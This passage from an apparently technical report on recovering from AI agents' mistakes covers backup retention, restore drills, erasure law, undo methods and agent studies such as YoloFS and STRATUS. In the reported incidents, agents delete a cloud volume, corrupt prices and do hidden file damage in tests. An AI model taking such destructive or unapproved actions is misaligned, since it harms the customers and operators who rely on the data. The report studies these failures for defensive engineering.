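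Another test, *InfraBench* (2026), had agents repair infrastructure faults such as failed disks and hung databases. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on durability and only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. Each group of checks came from a different mix of tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, a service that works after an agent repairs it may still have faults that no customer would notice for weeks.

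A single retention window would therefore be too short for some data or wastefully long for the rest. The table applies the retention condition to four kinds of damage at the booking service.

| Damage | How somebody would notice | Age of last clean copy | Time to notice | Time to start | Window must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted invoice volume (soft delete) | Opening it after a long weekend | 0 | 87 hours | 2 hours | 89 hours |
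| Altered reservations (nightly snapshots) | Weekly comparison with payment records | 1 day | 7 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Altered commission rates (weekly exports) | Monthly accounts | 7 days | 31 days | 3 days | 41 days |
| Overwritten contract (file versions) | Yearly renewal | 0 | 366 days | 3 days | 369 days |

RDS keeps automated backups for at most 35 days, so the commission rates need exports or manual snapshots as well.

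### Finding damage sooner

A company can also meet the condition by noticing damage sooner, which is often cheaper than keeping copies longer. For example, signed contracts should never change, so a nightly script could compare each contract with a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) saved at signing. This would cut the time to notice damage from a year to a day, and the required window from 369 days to four. The script and the saved fingerprints have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

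Google treats this kind of checking as the third layer of protection, after soft delete and backups. Gmail's developers run daily programs that look for inconsistencies in stored mail, and they expect to find data-corrupting bugs within 24 hours. Google Drive regularly checks that files match the listings in users' folders. Its engineers had also programmed the check to repair mismatches, so they could treat a 2013 fault that would have made files disappear as a routine bug and fix it after the weekend.

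These checks use a significant share of Gmail's computing capacity, and the largest is so slow that Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. A fault can therefore go undetected for up to two weeks, and the retention window has to allow for that delay. The checks are also hard to tune. One that is too strict fails after legitimate changes, so engineers stop using it, and one that is too lax misses real damage. Google advises checking only the rules whose violation would be disastrous for users. For the booking service, one such rule might be that every future reservation belongs to an existing guesthouse and has a price above zero.

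After the Google Music loss, Google also added monitoring for runaway deletions. It suggests an alert when the total deletion rate across all users is extreme, for example ten times its 95th percentile. This alert would catch an agent that empties a table, but not an agent that corrupts ten rows a night.

### Recent copies and older copies

How much data a restore loses depends on the kind of backup. Suppose the booking service takes 1,200 reservations a day, or 50 an hour, and an agent deletes the database at 18:00. Restoring the nightly snapshot from 02:00 loses 16 hours of reservations, about 800. Point-in-time recovery to within five minutes of the deletion loses about four. If the deletion happens just before the next snapshot, restoring the previous one loses nearly 1,200 reservations, while point-in-time recovery still loses about four.

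Older, less precise copies are still useful for failures that go unnoticed for days. If point-in-time recovery reaches back seven days and somebody discovers altered reservations nine days after the change, only a nightly snapshot from before the change will have the original values. Replacing the live database with that snapshot would discard nine days of reservations, about 10,800, so an engineer would copy only the damaged values from it.

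Companies can rarely afford to keep every copy at full precision for months, so they combine several kinds of backup. Google describes teams that take snapshots several hours apart and keep them for a few days, while also making cheaper copies every two days and keeping those longer. The University of Cambridge takes a simpler approach, keeping Cloud SQL backups for seven days and using database exports for anything older.

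Some of the cheaper copies are incremental, so each contains only the changes since the previous one. Google warns that after one full backup and three years of daily increments, a restore would have to process more than 1,000 copies in order, any of which might fail. With a full copy every week, a restore would need at most seven.

### GitLab's backups in January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how a human engineer accidentally deleted most of the live database. The automatic copying of data from the main server to a standby had stopped. The engineer meant to empty the standby's data folder before restarting the copying, but ran the command on the main server. The engineer noticed after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

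On paper, the company had several ways to recover:

| Copy | Intended use | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Daily database export to Amazon S3 | Recovery | An empty bucket |
| Daily disk snapshots on Azure | Replacing failed disks | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Standby database | Taking over from the main server | Engineers had already emptied it that evening |
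| Daily snapshot loaded into staging | Testing | A usable copy almost 24 hours old, and another about six hours old |

The exports had failed because the export program was for PostgreSQL 9.2, while the database ran version 9.6. The program stopped with an error each time, but nobody knew because the receiving mail system rejected the server's error emails, which lacked the sender authentication it required. The Azure snapshots were off because the team assumed its other backups were enough.

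The six-hour-old snapshot existed by luck. An engineer had made it by hand that afternoon to set up an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a full day of data. As it was, the company estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. (The code itself was stored separately and survived.)

The staging copy also lacked webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services. GitLab removed them whenever it loaded a snapshot into staging, so that a test system would not send them. The engineers had to set up a second database from the original snapshot to recover the webhooks. They also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that those records would not reuse numbers from the lost hours.

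GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the exports because nobody was responsible for them. One attempt to restore an export would have revealed the empty bucket. The company planned hourly snapshots, backup monitoring, automatic restore tests and a named owner for data durability. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, because there are many other ways to lose data. For the same reason, forbidding an agent to run one particular command leaves a company exposed to other kinds of data loss.

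GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) described another kind of copy, a replica deliberately kept behind the live database. A user had deleted a label (a tag for sorting tasks), which also removed it from every task that carried it. The deletion had not yet reached the replica, so GitLab could restore the data from it in under 90 minutes. The retention condition applies here too, since a delayed replica helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the replica applies it.

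### How long a restore takes

At 100 MB per second, loading the booking service's 360 GB database takes one hour. Copying the data in GitLab's restore took around 18 hours because staging used cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second, or 7.5 MB per second. At that speed, loading the booking service's database would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. With a four-hour recovery time objective, the faster disks leave three hours to find the copy, check the data and reconnect the website, while the slower disks would miss the objective on loading time alone.

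Few teams know how long a restore will take until they have tried one. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data, and its internal copies could not recover all of it. Google turned to offline tapes, which it had never used to restore live customer data on a large scale. Staff had simulated such a restore many times, so they could estimate how long it would take, and they restored every affected account within several hours of that estimate. The incident still lasted four days, which Google considers perhaps too long. It has since suggested 24 hours as a starting point for the maximum time that data in apps like Gmail may be unavailable.

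The Google Music restore was harder, even though the tape team had practised only weeks earlier. The team had to recover 1.5 petabytes of audio, about 4,000 times the size of the booking service's database, from 5,337 tapes stored offsite. Staff had learned in exercises that loading tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster than using the robots. But the storage vendor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, and 17 others were faulty. Google had estimated two days, but the restore took almost seven, including two lost to an unrelated outage.

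The tapes held 436,223 of the roughly 600,000 lost tracks. The program had deleted the rest before anyone backed them up, so no retention window could have covered them. Google replaced most of these from its store and had the affected users' software upload the users' own recordings again. Nightly backups would likewise miss a file that an agent deletes an hour after someone creates it.

### A restore drill

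A restore drill is a rehearsal in which somebody loads a real copy and measures the result. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging it by whether the data is intact, how long the restore took and how much recent work is missing. For the booking service, a drill could go as follows:

1. Invent a mistake and choose a copy. "An agent halved the room prices last Tuesday at 14:32" is a better test than "restore the latest backup", because the latest backup would contain the wrong prices. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents' saved states. An older copy that has passed its checks can be a better starting point than a newer one that the rules exclude, even though a system can restore either of them exactly.
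2. Restore the copy to an isolated place, such as a separate cloud account that can't reach customers. Otherwise the restored system might send guests last week's reminders again. The agent under test should have no access to this account.
3. Check the contents. An engineer counts the rows, finds the newest reservation and compares some bookings with payment records. The engineer then connects a copy of the website and makes a test booking, because a complete database is of little use if the application can't run on it. Opening a scanned document also tests whether the encryption key still works.
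4. Stop the clock when the test booking succeeds. The clock should start with the invented alarm, so that the time spent looking for passwords and instructions counts towards the recovery time objective. The age of the newest row shows whether the copy meets the recovery point objective.
5. Record the date, the copy, both measurements and everything that went wrong, and give each fault to a named person. Then delete the restored data, since it is another full set of customers' records.

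A failed drill should also change what the agent may do. If nobody could load the copy in the second account, deleting the database moves from R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible) until somebody fixes the problem and repeats the drill.

Software can run routine restore tests. GitLab now restores its main databases to a new server every day and runs queries on them. Every hour, it also restores a randomly chosen disk of code and checks it for recent changes. Grigorev also set up restore tests after the loss at DataTalks.Club. Google advises teams to automate such tests and run them continuously, because people lose interest in tedious manual ones. It also recommends an alert that goes off when the usual success signal doesn't arrive. Such an alert would have worked at GitLab in 2017, when the failure messages existed but never reached anyone.

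An automatic test can't show whether a tired engineer could follow the instructions at 3 a.m. GitLab also holds quarterly exercises in which staff simulate an incident and measure recovery time and data loss. A small company could reasonably test a restore automatically every week and hold a staff exercise twice a year. It should also run a test after any change to the database version, the backup program or its credentials, because a version change broke GitLab's exports. One named person should be responsible for the schedule, but a colleague who did not build the backups should carry out the exercise, using only the written instructions.

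GitLab doesn't run automatic restore tests on its file storage, on the grounds that versioning and soft delete already protect it. Skipping these tests is riskier when an agent has permission to change those settings. A short test that deletes a sample file and restores it would confirm that the protections are still on.

The undo features in agents' own software need testing as well. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 coding agents and similar systems. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. Rolling back the agent's own changes led to a full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did in 1 of 27. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work.

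Like other counts of public reports, these numbers aren't failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was in GitHub issues. AI agents did most of the classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The study is still a good reason to try an undo button on a test project before relying on it.

### The cost of keeping copies

Storage often costs less than expected. Thirty full daily copies of the booking service's database take up 10,800 GB, which costs $216 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. If 2% of the data changes each day, one full copy and 29 incremental ones take up about 569 GB and cost about $11 a month. Prices vary by provider and storage type, and the company must also pay for the servers that run restore tests.

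A company can save more by keeping only the data that its mistakes are likely to destroy. Arvind and Liu describe a log that stores the full contents of every row that Netflix's central deletion system removes. The log is kept in cheap file storage and expires after 30 days. Engineers can recover particular rows from it without loading a whole backup. They can't use it to repair a row that another program altered, because it contains only what the deletion system removed.

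Long retention has other drawbacks. Each copy has to be secured for as long as it exists, and a forgotten copy can leak. Arvind and Liu also point out that customers lose trust in a company that doesn't delete what it should.

### Erasure requests and backups

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people in many cases require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay". Britain has kept a similar rule. A deletion that a person requested may look identical in a database to one an agent made by mistake, yet the company has to make the requested deletion permanent and keep the mistaken one reversible.

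The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Right to erasure* that the duty to erase covers backups as well as live systems, but the data may remain in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it. Until then, the company must put the data "beyond use", which means keeping the backup but not using the data in it for any other purpose. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the copies. Suppose a guest asks for erasure on 3 June and the booking service deletes the live record that day. With a 35-day window, the last backup containing the guest's data expires on 8 July. The service has to reply by 3 July, so the reply should explain that a copy will exist until 8 July.

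Poland's regulator, UODO, is stricter. Its *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) says that a company must also erase the data from its backups without undue delay, and cannot refuse because it is unable to delete single records. It cites government advice to load the backup, delete the record and make a new backup, which the advice describes as rather time-consuming. The booking service, with 14 nightly copies of 360 GB each, would need at least 14 hours per request just to load them. Backups locked in compliance mode are even harder to reconcile with UODO's position.

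EU regulators have not settled the matter. The European Data Protection Board coordinated an investigation by 32 data protection authorities and reported the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups, and many companies had no specific procedure for them. The board accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable. When it isn't, the board expects companies to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. It is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. Until it issues that guidance, a company with Polish customers would be unwise to rely on the British approach.

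The retention condition can help justify a window. Jisc's *GDPR* (2017), from the organisation that runs the network for British universities, argues that each backup needs to exist only for as long as it takes to discover that the original is gone. The condition gives the shortest safe window, and privacy law makes it hard to defend a much longer one. A company that notices damage sooner can therefore reduce its storage bill and the time that customers' data stays in its backups after being erased elsewhere. It can also keep backups of personal data for a shorter time than backups of data such as server settings.

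Any restore can bring back personal data that was erased after the backup was made. An inspection questionnaire from the Danish regulator, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*, asks companies how they prevent this, and how they protect the deletion logs they need to rerun after loading an older backup. The booking service could keep a list of erased guests' internal numbers, without their names, and delete those guests' data again before it opens a restored database to users. It has to keep the list for at least as long as its oldest backup, and outside the database, because restoring Monday's copy would otherwise also remove every request added to the list after Monday.

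## Undoing an agent's action when other work has followed

A restore can wipe out later work, such as new bookings, staff corrections and erasure requests. A company can keep more of this work by undoing less, but it then needs a more detailed record of what the agent changed.

### Four ways back

Suppose someone asks the booking service's agent to put one guesthouse's rooms on sale, but it cuts the price of 40 rooms at several guesthouses from €90 to €45.

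| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The database provider takes a snapshot |
| 10:05 | The agent halves the price of 40 rooms |
| 10:20 | An owner notices one of the wrong prices and sets it to €95 |
| 10:20 to 11:00 | Guests make 12 reservations, two of them at the halved price |
| 11:00 | An engineer discovers the mistake |

If the engineer replaces the live database with the 10:00 snapshot, the agent's prices disappear, but so do the owner's correction and all 12 reservations. The 12 guests still have confirmations, but the website offers their rooms to other people. A test that compared the database with its state at 10:00 would report a perfect recovery.

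The engineer could instead reverse only the agent's change, by writing €90 back to those of the 40 rooms still priced at €45. This corrects 39 rooms, leaves the owner's €95 price unchanged and keeps every reservation. It requires a record of which rows the agent changed, with the old and new value of each.

Neither method settles what happens to the two guests who booked at €45. The company can honour the price, or cancel the bookings and offer vouchers. Either would be a compensating action, which the company accepts in place of an exact restoration.

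The remaining option, merging, suits text such as contracts and configuration files, where several people may have edited different parts of the same file.

| Way back | What it needs | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a whole copy | A copy from before the mistake | Nothing worth keeping has happened since | Erasing later work |
| Reversing one change | The old and new value of each item the agent changed | The agent changed a known set of records | Overwriting a newer value, unless the program checks first |
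| Merging | The text before the agent's edit, just after it, and now | People have edited other parts of the text | Edits to the same lines need a person |
| Compensating | A further action with a known cost | Somebody outside has already acted on the change | Fees, delays and lasting differences |

Restoring a whole copy is still the obvious choice after a total loss, because the deleted database can't contain later work that the restore would overwrite. But later work can still accumulate elsewhere. PocketOS ran for about two days on a three-month-old copy while its customers rebuilt bookings by hand. When Railway recovered the newer data, somebody presumably had to combine the two sets of records.

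### Restoring and merging files

Waghmare and Sufi, whose five reversibility classes depend on what an agent can restore, also tested how undoing an agent's edit affects a colleague's later work. They had an agent's tool edit a text file and, in some cases, made a further edit to stand for a colleague's. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit: restoring the saved copy unconditionally, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge.

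A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit while keeping later changes to the same file. Suppose an agent mistakenly changes the check-out time in a guesthouse's rules from 11:00 to 10:00, and a colleague later adds a paragraph about parking. The merge program compares the text just after the agent's edit with the current text to find what the colleague added, then adds that paragraph to the text from before the agent's edit. The result has the right check-out time and the parking rules. If the colleague had instead changed the check-out line to "10:00, or noon on Sundays", the two edits would overlap. The program could not safely combine them, so it would leave the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

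Each result below was the same for all four test files.

| After the agent's edit | Whole copy restored | Restored only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Original text back | Original text back | Original text back |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stopped; file left as it was | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
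| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stopped; file left as it was | Stopped; file left as it was |

Restoring the whole copy therefore erased later work in all eight cases where later work existed. The other 12 of the 48 observations came from tests in which the copy was unavailable. Stopping is safer than erasing later work, but the agent's mistake stays in the file until somebody deals with it, so the company also needs an alert and a person to receive it.

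The four files differed only in their characters (plain or Unicode) and line endings, so they are nearly one case repeated four times. The results are still convincing on the main point, since restoring an old file can't preserve words that were never in it. They are much weaker evidence of how often merging works. Real files contain longer and messier edits, and a merge can combine two paragraphs cleanly even if they now contradict each other.

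### Undo steps in Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six existing tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database that fits in one file. They tried 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each (32 observations), and repeating all of them produced the same outcomes. The table shows the most informative scenarios. In every row, both sets of test data gave the same result.

| What the agent did | What happened next | Undo step | Result |
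|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a commit (a new version) in Git | Nothing | Soft reset to the previous commit | Earlier state back |
| Saved a commit that completed a merge | Nothing | Soft reset to the previous commit | Files back, but not the record of the unfinished merge |
| Saved a commit in Git | A colleague saved another | Soft reset to the previous commit | Colleague's commit removed, agent's still there |
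| Created a table in SQLite | A colleague added a row | Deleting the table | Colleague's row erased |
| Changed a row in SQLite | A colleague changed another row | Writing the old value back if the agent's value was still there | Agent's change undone, colleague's kept |
| Changed a row in SQLite | A colleague changed the same row | Writing the old value back if the agent's value was still there | Nothing written; colleague's value kept |

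The removed commit is the most worrying result because the undo step took out a colleague's commit and left the agent's in the history. The step was a soft reset to the previous commit, which counts back from the newest one, and the colleague had committed after the agent. The colleague's file remained on disk, so someone who noticed could have committed it again. A simple check that the newest commit was still the agent's stopped the reset in both tests. Git's "revert" command adds a new commit that reverses a named older one, so it doesn't depend on which commit is newest.

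Deleting the new SQLite table returned the database to its exact starting state, but it also deleted a row that a colleague had since added. A check that looked only for the starting state would have passed despite this loss. When a guard checked for later rows, it blocked the deletion.

Some undo steps failed even though nobody else had changed anything. In Git, a developer can stage part of a file's changes, which marks them for the next commit. After the agent's tool unstaged a partly staged file, staging it again selected the whole current file instead of the part the developer had chosen. In SQLite, the tool had already made its changes permanent by the time it returned, so the database's rollback command had nothing to cancel.

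These were controlled tests on one machine with invented data, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to examine particular recovery claims, so the results can't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. The simulated colleagues always finished before the undo began. In practice, somebody might save a file between a program's check and its restore, and no test covered that. The conditional SQLite update is better protected because the database checks and changes the value in a single operation.

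This is a good reason for the booking service to log the old and new value of every price change instead of relying on a tool's advertised undo.

### Compensating actions

Some tasks change several systems that no single snapshot covers. Database researchers have long handled these with a saga, which splits a long task into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, a program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

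*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of agents. In its travel example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system can cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, so that it can cancel and replan only the affected part of the trip.

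Cancelling a booking doesn't fully undo it. If the airline charges €150 to cancel and the railway €20, the traveller has paid €170 for no trip. The system therefore has to store each booking's reference, price and cancellation deadline outside the model, which may lose these details in a long conversation.

The booking service could use a saga to register a new guesthouse. Its agent would create a storage folder, add a web address, issue an access key and then send a welcome email. If issuing the key failed, the program would remove the address and delete the folder. But if the owner had already uploaded photos to the folder, deleting it would destroy the owner's work, just as deleting the SQLite table did. SagaLLM is designed without strict isolation, so other people may see and use the results of early steps before the whole task is complete. Every compensating action therefore needs its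 own check for work done since the step it undoes.

The evidence for SagaLLM concerns planning more than recovery. In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested it and four language models on planning problems, including a family dinner disrupted by a delayed flight. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline, although both broke the instructions. SagaLLM stored the family's whereabouts and the rules separately, and returned to the last saved state before planning again. This is a sensible way to keep a plan consistent, but the test didn't require any airline or hotel to accept a cancellation. Current models are also much stronger than those tested.

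Products for running agents have barely adopted the idea. Hapuarachchi, who collected the public reports of failed recoveries, also examined 38 coding agents and agent platforms. None provided compensating actions for changes that an agent had made in outside systems. Two could clean up when a later step failed, but only by removing their own records. Experiments had measured compensation in three of 12 research systems. For now, a company that wants a saga has to write the compensating actions itself.

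### When nobody knows whether a step succeeded

Compensation also depends on knowing which steps took effect. Suppose an agent asks a payment company to charge a guest €200, and the connection drops before any confirmation arrives. Trying again would charge the guest twice if the first charge succeeded, and a later refund could give away €200 if it failed.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. In 2,880 pairs of runs, an agent attempted the same task once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The agents used two small Llama models and completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When an agent completed the normal run, it completed the paired faulty run only 46.7% of the time. Agents using the simplest method, which repeated a call after any error, duplicated an action in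 53.3% of trials.

An idempotency key can prevent a retry from repeating an action. It is a label the program attaches to a request and sends again with any retry, so the server can recognise the repeat. Keys cut the share of trials with a duplicate from 60% to zero for subscription renewals and from 35% to zero for wire transfers. But the server has to support them. In five tasks where it didn't, every trial ended in a duplicate, with or without a key. Across all 12 tasks, the benefit of keys varied too much for the average to be statistically clear.

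The two models are far below the current frontier, although Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal and faulty runs with commercial models. A better model may check whether the charge exists before trying again, but only if the payment company offers a way to look it up. An operator should check for that, and for support for keys, before connecting an agent. The experiments did not cover a failure in the middle of a compensating action, which would leave the company with two uncertain results instead of one.

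### Undoing repairs that make a cloud service worse

An agent that repairs a broken service often has to try several things, and a failed attempt may do further damage. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that undoes a failed attempt before making another. One agent detects the fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth, the undo agent, reverses the repair if it makes things worse. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

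STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a single number:

severity = *w*₁ × active alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair attempt then goes through these steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs a limited series of commands, at most 20.
3. It measures the severity again.
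4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent returns the system to the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, and ends at 9, so the repair stays. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, which raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Every attempt therefore ends at or below its starting severity, so a series of attempts can never end worse than the original fault.

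That guarantee applies only between attempts. Chen and colleagues call the rise to 30 "hidden" because the other agents don't see it, but customers would still experience it.

The undo agent works through a stack of actions, reversing the newest first. If the repair agent changed a program's settings twice and then deleted a running copy of the program, the undo agent replaces the deleted copy before reversing the two settings changes. It does not decide which actions should be undone. STRATUS rejects actions that have no undo step or converts them into ones that do. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

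Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud services from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Each problem contains a deliberate fault, such as a wrong network setting, that the agent must repair. All the results below used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Repair problems | Solved by STRATUS | Solved by the benchmark's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 13 | 69.2% (9 problems) | 46.2% |
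| ITBench | 18 | 50.0% (9 problems) | 9.2% |

STRATUS solved 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems when limited to one attempt per problem, 3 with several attempts but no undo, and 9 with several attempts and undo. Without undo, each new attempt began from whatever the last one had left behind. The sample is small, but the difference is large and the explanation is plausible, because a failed repair leaves a second fault on top of the original. The extra attempts added time and cost. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's own agent.

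The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. In eight of its problems, STRATUS took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when a failing program restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a persistent fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, lists STRATUS's rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

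STRATUS would also have trouble with the booking service's price mistake. It lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, so no other agent's work can follow a bad repair before the undo, but this doesn't restrict guests or engineers. If twelve people book during a repair, returning to the recorded state could remove their reservations, depending on what the record includes. The severity number doesn't count lost data either. An agent that replaced a damaged database with an empty one might clear every alert, and only the rule against irreversible actions would prevent this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo remains hard when applications hold their own data or interact with outside systems.

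### Holding file changes until a person accepts them

Another approach is to keep the agent's changes separate until someone has looked at them. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 public reports of misused files, built YoloFS, a filesystem that does this on a user's own machine. A filesystem is the layer of an operating system through which programs read and write files.

When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file untouched. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened, so it can keep working. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. The agent can't commit its own changes. When the task ends, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits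 them to the real files or discards them.

This avoids several gaps in the usual tools. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and the agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history. A snapshot of the whole disk covers everything, but restoring it may also discard the user's later work. An agent's own undo button may miss changes too. In a report that Hapuarachchi collected, the "revert" button in the coding tool Kilo Code undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

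Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command that supposedly checked code for errors also deleted source files. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not hint that it should look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of deployment. The real files were still intact because nobody had committed the changes, but the user would have to read the list of changes before committing to catch the damage.

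In a second test, the agent attempted 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. It succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because YoloFS asks about access to particular files and folders, mainly outside the project, instead of about individual commands.

The damage was probably easier to spot than it would be in real work. The projects in the 11 tasks had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so one missing file stood out. A real build can change thousands of files, and a single wrong deletion could be easy to miss among them. Speed is less of a concern. In a test on the Linux source code, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

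Later work can still be lost when the user commits the agent's changes. If a colleague edits the real version of a contract while the agent's version is waiting for review, applying the agent's version would apparently overwrite the colleague's edit. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts between sessions to other systems. Before committing, a cautious user would check whether the real files have changed since the session began.

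### What does not carry over to cloud resources

YoloFS can hold back a change because every file operation on the machine passes through it. A request to a cloud provider goes out over the network, and the provider acts on it at once. The command that deleted the PocketOS volume did not need to change a local file. YoloFS might have prompted the user before the agent opened the file containing the token, but once the request was sent, discarding the session would not have restored the volume.

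Discarding local changes can even make matters worse. Suppose an agent inside YoloFS creates ten servers with Terraform's "apply". If the user then discards the session, the updated state file disappears, but the servers keep running and costing money. The next "apply" would plan to create ten more, much as happened to Grigorev.

STRATUS can undo changes in a cloud service because its test systems run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers. Kubernetes keeps a description of what should be running and continually adjusts the real system to match, so STRATUS can often undo a change in settings by restoring the old description. But the description of a database server doesn't contain the customers' records, and recreating the server from it would produce a working but empty database. To recover the records, a company also needs snapshots or logs of the data.

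To hold back changes in the cloud, the company needs a substitute for YoloFS's waiting area. Terraform's plan is one, as long as a person reads it and the agent has no other way to reach the provider. Another is a copy of the production system, where the agent tries a database migration on last night's data before an engineer runs the same steps on the live database. Soft delete gives similar protection for deletions. These all take more effort than installing a filesystem, and each covers only some of the operations an agent's token allows.

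### Effects outside any rollback

None of these methods can take back a sent message or a revealed secret, or reverse what somebody has already done because of a payment. YoloFS asks permission before an agent reads a secret, because nothing it stores could undo the read.

Researchers have given this part of the problem little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories and other records between tasks, and found that only 27 included a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct a remembered fact, and others compensate for a half-finished task. Undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work and concentrates on agents' memory, so the figure doesn't measure how many infrastructure tools offer an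 undo. It also found that two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

Rolling back the agent itself can also make it repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays a supplier €500 at 14:00 and crashes, and an engineer restarts it from a checkpoint saved at 13:55. The agent's restored memory contains the task but not the payment, so it may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may repeat. The booking service could do the same by keeping a list of payments and sent messages next to its list of erased guests, outside anything it might restore.

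## Limiting how much agents may change or destroy in a period

An engineer can correct 40 wrong prices by hand, but correcting 40,000 that are mixed with later bookings could take days. Limiting how much agents may change in a period keeps more mistakes small enough to repair. Google has used such limits in its datacentres since 2009, years before language models could run commands.

### Google's constraint service

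Google's software repairs, installs and retires datacentre machines automatically. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes two accidents at the company.

In one incident, an engineer wanted to erase the disks of a single rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of files close to users. A bug in the query that selected the machines sent every machine in the network to have its disks erased. Users' requests slowed down, Google's internal network became congested, and the cleanup took two days of manual work.

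The other accident involved a script that sent retired network switches to be decommissioned. The data it relied on had changed, and the script matched every load balancer that handled traffic entering the datacentres. Luckily for Google, the change of status had not reached the load balancers, so they kept working.

The engineer and the script were presumably both allowed to retire machines, so stricter permissions might not have helped. The causes were also unrelated, so it was hard to prevent the next accident by fixing programs one at a time. Google instead built a central service, called SRSly, that other programs query before they act.

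A request to SRSly specifies an entity, such as one load balancer, and an intent, such as decommissioning it. SRSly checks each constraint that applies to that combination. If any constraint fails, SRSly rejects the request and gives a reason. If all of them pass, it approves the request and records the approval so that it can count earlier approvals when it evaluates the next request.

Perot and Schulman describe five types of constraint. The last column adapts each to the invented booking service.

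| Constraint | Google's example | Possible rule for the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decommission at most 1% of a datacentre's load balancers per hour | Overwrite at most 20 draft contracts a day |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a datacentre's content delivery machines rebooting at once | Take one web server offline at a time |
| Policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | Delete a volume only if no program has used it for 30 days |
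| Service health | Don't affect Google Web Search if its on-call engineer has had a recent alert | Don't deploy new versions within an hour of an outage |
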